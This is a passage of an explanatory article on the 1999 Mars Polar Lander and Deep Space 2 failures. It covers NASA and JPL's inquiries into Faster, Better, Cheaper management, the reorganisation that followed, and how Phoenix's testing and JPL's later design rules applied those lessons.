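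Engine shutdown cannot explain why the two Deep Space 2 probes were also silent. A failure of the lander to separate from the cruise stage could explain all three losses, because the probes could not have separated either. The board examined this possibility closely because all three spacecraft were lost. It could not rule it out, but considered it unlikely because the circuits for the explosive release devices had worked in every test before launch.

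The probes also had enough weaknesses to make separate failures believable. JPL's investigators found four plausible causes and could not choose among them: the probes might have bounced off the surface, suffered battery or electronic failure on impact, come to rest on their sides, or lost radio contact because the thin Martian air broke down electrically around their antennas. The project carried out more than 50 impact tests but never fired a complete, powered probe into the ground. It cancelled a planned test of this kind, with the agreement of senior managers at JPL and NASA, to protect the schedule and use the hardware elsewhere. The batteries that flew came from a batch that arrived too late for impact testing, and one of eight cells from the previous batch had been damaged. Nobody could check the probes' condition once they were attached to the cruise stage. The Young team concluded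 that the probes "were not ready for launch".

### Searches for the lander

Finding the wreck could resolve some of this uncertainty. For example, if the lander is well away from its parachute and rear shell, it probably separated from them and began its powered descent.

JPL stopped trying to contact the lander on 17 January 2000, but resumed later that month after Stanford University reported a faint signal in earlier recordings. The signal came from Stanford's own receiver. Meanwhile, Mars Global Surveyor photographed more than 300 square kilometres around the landing site. At the camera's best resolution of 1.5 metres per pixel, the lander would have filled one or two of the nearly 150 million pixels in an image. Three organisations found no conclusive trace of it.

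Two possible sightings of the lander were later reported, but neither was confirmed. In 2001, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, a US intelligence agency, reported features that might be the lander's hardware. NASA suggested that they could be camera noise, according to SpaceDaily. In May 2005, the Mars Global Surveyor camera team announced another candidate, with an apparent parachute and a pale spot where the lander might be. The team obtained a sharper image that September, on its sixth attempt. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005) explains that the "parachute" was a sunlit hillside and the "lander" was noise in a single pixel.

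The search then passed to HiRISE, a camera on the newer Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter with a resolution of about 25 centimetres per pixel (Scientific American, *Mars Polar Lander wreck may be hidden in plain sight*). By May 2008, the mission had publicly released its images of the area (Emily Lakdawalla, Planetary Society, *Hunting for Mars Polar Lander with HiRISE*, May 2008). The HiRISE team invited the public to look for the lander but expected dust and ice to have covered the debris.

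In *Discouraging the search for Mars Polar Lander*, Lakdawalla (2012) advised volunteers against searching alone. She noted that the Phoenix lander had reached the northern polar plains intact in 2008, but after two Martian winters its parachute and the dark marks around its landing site were no longer visible, even though searchers knew exactly where to look. Mars Polar Lander had been on the surface for more than six Martian years, probably in pieces and on rougher ground. Lakdawalla thought the only real hope was an organised project that would divide the images into small sections and train volunteers to recognise objects of the right size.

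## What comparing missions showed, and what NASA and JPL changed

The units error and the touchdown flaw had little in common technically, but they came from the same project, and checks meant to catch such mistakes missed both. To find out why, the Young team compared Mars '98 with JPL's other deep-space missions under Faster, Better, Cheaper. Mars Global Surveyor, Pathfinder and Deep Space 1, which launched in 1998 to demonstrate 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, had succeeded. The two Mars '98 spacecraft and Deep Space 2 had failed.

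### Successes and failures side by side

In its summary for NASA, the team attributed the difference mainly to management. It paid particular attention to margins, meaning the spare mass, power, time and money that a project can use when something goes wrong.

| Project | Manager | Margins | Use of JPL's experts | Testing and other proven practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor (success) | Experienced | Adequate | Effective | Rigorous |
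| Pathfinder (success) | Experienced | Adequate | Effective | Rigorous |
| Deep Space 1 (success) | Inexperienced, but senior managers helped | Inadequate until the project cut its goals and delayed its launch | Effective after early problems | Mixed |
| Mars '98 (both spacecraft lost) | Inexperienced, with too little senior help | Inadequate | Sharply limited, largely for lack of money | Significant gaps in analysis, testing and reviews |
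| Deep Space 2 (both probes lost) | Inexperienced, with too little senior help | Inadequate | Inconsistent | Too weak for the probes to be ready for launch |

Deep Space 1 began with many of the weaknesses of the failed missions. JPL's senior managers then stepped in and brought in the laboratory's specialists, and the project launched several months late with reduced goals. It could launch late because it was a technology test that did not have to reach a planet. Mars '98 had a launch window of about a month, and the next one was 26 months away.

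The team also blamed the orbiter's loss partly on JPL's decision to give Mars '98 one manager for development and another for operations. Every other project in the comparison had a single manager throughout, though one of them, Deep Space 2, still failed.

In its full report to NASA, the team went further than its evidence when it concluded that new technology caused none of the failures. Deep Space 2 carried ten new technologies and sent back no data, and the team listed the cause of its failure as unknown in the same report.

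### What the comparison cannot prove

Comparing six missions after the fact can suggest causes but cannot establish them. The team already knew which missions had failed when it judged their margins, and any margin looks inadequate after a spacecraft is lost. The orbiter and the lander also shared a manager, a budget and a contractor, so the sample is effectively five projects. A trait shared by three of the five has a one in ten chance of matching the three successes by coincidence, and the team considered many traits.

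These traits also tend to occur together. A project short of money hires fewer people, tests less and consults fewer experts, so the comparison cannot show how much each shortage mattered. The team's explanation is better supported by the detailed histories of the two losses, in which investigators could identify the test that nobody ran or the engineer who missed a meeting.

For its second report to NASA, the Stephenson board used a wider sample, tabulating the problems found by eight investigations and studies, including inquiries into the Lewis and Widefield Infrared Explorer satellites and an assessment of the space shuttle. Inadequate reviews, poor risk management and insufficient testing each appeared in six of the eight, and poor communication in five. Most of the board's material came from failures, so the board could not tell how often successful projects had the same problems. The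 Young team's sample included successes but was very small. The two studies' agreement about testing, reviews and risk management is more persuasive than either study alone.

The board also found that NASA already had rules covering most of these problems. Projects had not followed them, or the rules were inadequate, or both.

### Why only risk could vary

The Young team's central argument was that a planetary project could usually vary only its margin and its risk. The positions of the planets fixed the launch date, the choice of rocket fixed the spacecraft's weight, and the instruments NASA had selected fixed what the spacecraft had to do. Under Faster, Better, Cheaper, the cost was fixed too.

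Suppose an engineer on such a project finds that a part needs two more weeks of testing. With no spare time in the schedule, and no way to launch late, remove an instrument or pay for a second shift, the project shortens the test and accepts a greater risk of failure. Each small decision like this adds risk, so the mission can become more dangerous without anyone deciding that it should.

Mars '98 started with inadequate margins, and then its scientific payload grew. NASA gave it some relief on the launch vehicle, but not enough.

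The argument explains why the project took so many risks, but it treats the budget as fixed. NASA could have paid more, flown one spacecraft instead of two, or removed instruments. The team's account of how Headquarters and JPL dealt with each other helps explain why it did none of these.

### How Headquarters and JPL misread each other

NASA Headquarters gave JPL a set of objectives, requirements and constraints. JPL's managers took them as orders and believed they could not ask for more money. They also worried about losing business, so they advocated for the program and tried to keep Headquarters happy as a customer, when they should have set out the risks. Headquarters took their enthusiasm as agreement that the plan was workable.

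NASA Headquarters made matters worse by having no single office in charge of Mars, so JPL received requests from several parts of NASA, some of which conflicted. JPL and Lockheed Martin worked well together day to day, but the company's senior managers never formally told JPL about the project's risks or its departures from accepted practice.

Edward Stone, JPL's director, said he had not suspected a problem. "The reviews basically supported that we were meeting the challenge," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Casani board's findings suggest how this could happen. Its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (JPL, 2000) concluded that design reviews had identified most of the technical issues the board later examined. But the project's flight system manager chaired all the reviews of the lander's subsystems, and the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's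 word that it had dealt with a concern, without an independent technical check. A manager who saw only that every item was closed would have had little reason to worry.

### Did the policy fail, or its execution?

Both NASA inquiries defended Faster, Better, Cheaper. The Young team called it effective "if properly applied" and saw no other affordable way to meet NASA's goals. The Stephenson board opposed a return to long, expensive projects, but it wanted mission success to take priority over cost and schedule, a principle it called "Mission Success First". It also warned that some projects then under way might carry unacceptable risks.

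The board proposed that NASA compare its risk estimates with actual results. If every project launches with an estimated risk of failure below 5 percent but 30 percent of missions fail, the estimates need revising. The board also recommended that an underfunded project get more money or consider cancellation before going ahead.

Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, thought the missions could probably have succeeded "if we were a little less cheap", but Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House subcommittee on space, called more funding "the easy way out". Cowing (2000) observed in *A Year of Mars News* that NASA was reluctant to suggest that its cherished approach was broken, although Goldin admitted that the agency had pushed too far.

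The Casani board warned against rejecting all of the projects' methods "out of hand" and wanted later projects to improve them. It thought Mars '98 had been broadly right to reuse existing designs, buy off-the-shelf parts and replace some tests with analysis. It objected to particular choices, such as relying on computer models of the pulsed engines and the landing radar without thoroughly validating the models.

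Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Under the definition the Young team wrote after the losses, a project that skimped on testing had not properly applied Faster, Better, Cheaper, so its failure could never count against the policy. It is more useful to ask whether a mission's budget can pay for the necessary checks, as Pathfinder's could and Mars '98's could not. NASA set the Mars '98 budget without defining which savings were acceptable, so execution failed at Headquarters as well as in Pasadena and Denver. A failure of execution at Headquarters is hard to separate from a failure of policy.

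### New offices and a slower program

NASA reorganised quickly. In late March 2000, it appointed Scott Hubbard, from its Ames Research Center, as the single director of the Mars program at Headquarters (NASA, 2000). On 30 March, Stone announced a Mars Program Office and a new directorate for building planetary spacecraft, both reporting directly to him. In JPL's *New Mars Management and Flight Projects Offices Created* (2000), he described them as "directly responsive" to the Young team's recommendations. A week later, JPL named Firouz Naderi to run the Mars office (JPL, 2000). Thomas Gavin, formerly deputy head of the directorate that had been responsible for these projects, took charge of the new one.

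JPL's response to the split between development and operations was less clear. The Young team wanted each project manager to stay responsible from the first plans to the end of the mission. Stone moved Mars spacecraft operations to another directorate, which already ran NASA's network of deep-space antennas. A project manager could still have worked across both organisations, but the new structure did not guarantee it.

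A new JPL director reorganised the laboratory again in 2001. According to Spaceflight Now's *New JPL director announces lab reorganization*, Naderi took on solar system programs as well as Mars, while a separate directorate handled planetary flight projects. Hubbard left Headquarters that spring after about a year. Spaceflight Now reported that Weiler credited him with a "top-to-bottom reorganization" of the Mars program.

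NASA also changed the program's timetable. It had chosen Mars Polar Lander's landing system before Pathfinder reached Mars, and the next lander was well into development when Mars Polar Lander failed. Hubbard said that NASA would plan missions at four-year intervals so that engineers could apply lessons from one to the next. Cowing reported that the new plan allowed about $300 million for each of two rovers to be launched in 2003. NASA had developed both Mars '98 spacecraft for less than two-thirds of the amount allowed for one rover, although the figures may not cover the same costs.

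### From the 2001 lander to Phoenix

NASA's most immediate decision was what to do with the lander already under construction for 2001, which was nearly a copy of the one it had lost. The agency announced in late March 2000 that it was cancelling the lander. That announcement is the best evidence for the date, because it records Weiler's decision as he made it, but other accounts differ. A JPL article from 2008 gives February 2000, and Cowing describes the cancellation as part of the planning that summer. The Los Angeles Times called the decision a delay until at least 2003.

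The lander went into storage. In August 2003, NASA selected a proposal from Peter Smith's team at the University of Arizona to fly it to the Martian arctic as Phoenix. JPL managed the project, and Lockheed Martin again built the spacecraft. Barry Goldstein, the project manager, inherited 42 actions from the reviews of the failed lander and its successor. Goldstein (2013), in *Working With a Team of Zealots & Skeptics*, recalls telling his landing team that he would recommend against launching if it only completed those actions. The Casani board had similarly advised the 2001 project to keep looking for problems beyond those the board had listed.

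Goldstein deliberately put two kinds of people on the team. The "zealots" had created the original landing system and believed that it was sound but had suffered from cost-cutting. The "skeptics" had no attachment to it and questioned every assumption. Together they found more than a dozen further problems, including these:

- Connectors between the lander and its cruise stage might not separate properly in the cold. The team loosened the fit and added heaters.
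- Pieces of the discarded cruise stage could survive entry and hit the lander from behind. The team delayed a turn until after separation, which moved the lander out of their path.
- The parachute had a 3 to 5 percent chance of touching the lander after release, depending on the wind. The team programmed the lander to steer away from it in light winds.

The most serious problem the team found was in the radar, which was originally designed as an altimeter for fighter jets. Engineers flew it for more than 60 hours and dropped it 72 times over three kinds of terrain. Then, four months before the spacecraft was due to leave for Florida, a JPL engineer noticed odd results in a simulation. The radar could register the falling heat shield as the ground, and the lander would then calculate an altitude much lower than its real one. "It would be a guaranteed failure," the chief engineer, Dara Sabahi,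 said in NASA's *Intense Testing Paved Phoenix Road to Mars* (2008). The team changed the timing of the radar pulses and kept testing after launch.

The Casani board had already considered whether Mars Polar Lander's radar might lock onto its heat shield, and it had asked the 2001 project to correct software that might mistake the shield for the ground. But it did not include the problem among its seven plausible causes of the loss. The later discovery makes a failure earlier in the descent somewhat easier to believe, since a lander misled by its radar might never have reached 40 metres with its engines running normally. It does not prove that this happened, because Phoenix's radar and software were not identical to Mars Polar Lander's.

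Phoenix landed safely on 25 May 2008, confirmed water ice just below the surface and worked for five months instead of the planned three. Its success is good evidence that thorough testing works, but weaker evidence that a cheap mission can afford it, because Goldstein explained that the team could concentrate its resources on tests only because it already had so much of the hardware.

### Rules and software tools

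JPL has written many of the inquiries' recommendations into its standing rules. The current edition of its design principles, in force since 16 October 2025, covers all the space flight projects JPL manages, including those that contractors build (JPL, 2025). To depart from a requirement, a project team must explain the risk in writing. In a standard case, nine managers and technical authorities must approve the exception, including JPL's chief engineer and the manager of the group delivering the work.

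| Recommendation in 2000 | Documented response |
|---|---|
| Put one office in charge of Mars | Headquarters and JPL each created one in spring 2000 |
| Involve line managers, who run JPL's permanent technical groups | They must approve exceptions to the design rules |
| Test the spacecraft as it will fly | JPL made this a design principle |
| Inject faults into software tests to find hidden flaws | The design rules include fault-protection checks and stress tests |
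| Use fault trees to search for possible failures | Phoenix's skeptics searched for failures beyond the inherited list |
| Send telemetry during critical events | The rules require it for most NASA missions |
| Report back to whoever raised a concern | Managers have a formal way to settle disagreements over exceptions |

The procedure for exceptions is narrower than what the Casani board wanted. The board recommended that anyone who raised a concern at a review should see the project's answer and be able to take the matter further, though not veto the decision. The procedure gives senior staff that kind of say, but the board also had in mind the engineer who had noticed the problem.

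JPL also set up a Laboratory for Reliable Software and recruited Gerard Holzmann, a specialist in software verification, to develop it (JPL, 2003). In *Ruling Out Bad Behavior*, an interview in Caltech's *ENGenious*, Holzmann says the group introduced a coding standard and static analysers, which search a program for common defects without running it. These tools probably would not have caught either of the 1999 errors. An analyser usually cannot determine whether a number represents newtons or pounds, and the touchdown program was valid code written from an incomplete specification. Both errors called for tests of whether the software achieved its purpose.

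### Whether the lessons lasted

JPL's next four Mars landings all succeeded: the rovers Spirit and Opportunity in January 2004, Phoenix in 2008 and the much larger rover Curiosity in August 2012. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because four landings that each had an independent 80 percent chance of success would all succeed about 41 percent of the time. While the first two rovers were on their way, Goldstein told his team that they would be lucky to land, even though JPL had tested the rovers as thoroughly as any previous spacecraft.

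These missions offer better evidence about telemetry. Spirit stopped communicating on its eighteenth Martian day. Engineers used the timing of its occasional signals and a little data to work out that its computer kept restarting, and the rover recovered. Controllers learned of Curiosity's landing 14 minutes after it happened, the time the radio signal took to reach Earth. Mars Polar Lander was not due to transmit until 24 minutes after touchdown.

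The Phoenix team also avoided some of the overconfidence that had surrounded the orbiter. The lander's robotic arm used motors from the same batch as those on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which had far outlasted their design life. After tests found broken parts in two of the spare motors, the team retested Phoenix's motors instead of relying on the rovers' record, and asked a NASA engineering safety group for an independent opinion.

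JPL links many of its design principles to the lessons behind them, partly so that later editors do not unknowingly undo a correction made after an earlier failure. One principle calls for every mission to provide the data needed to prevent a repeat of any failure, "even if the mission is lost". The specific rule on live telemetry, however, is compulsory for most NASA missions but only recommended for class D, the category in which NASA accepts the most risk to keep costs down.

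A low-cost mission can therefore still omit the descent data that Mars Polar Lander lacked without seeking a formal exception. Even where the rule is compulsory, requiring nine signatures does not guarantee a sound decision, because senior managers at JPL and Headquarters had also approved the lander's plan to send no data during descent. The written explanation of the risk may matter more, provided that it covers the risk to the next mission as well as the current one. How well these measures work depends on whether projects follow the rules when money is short, and in 2000 the Stephenson board found that projects often did not.
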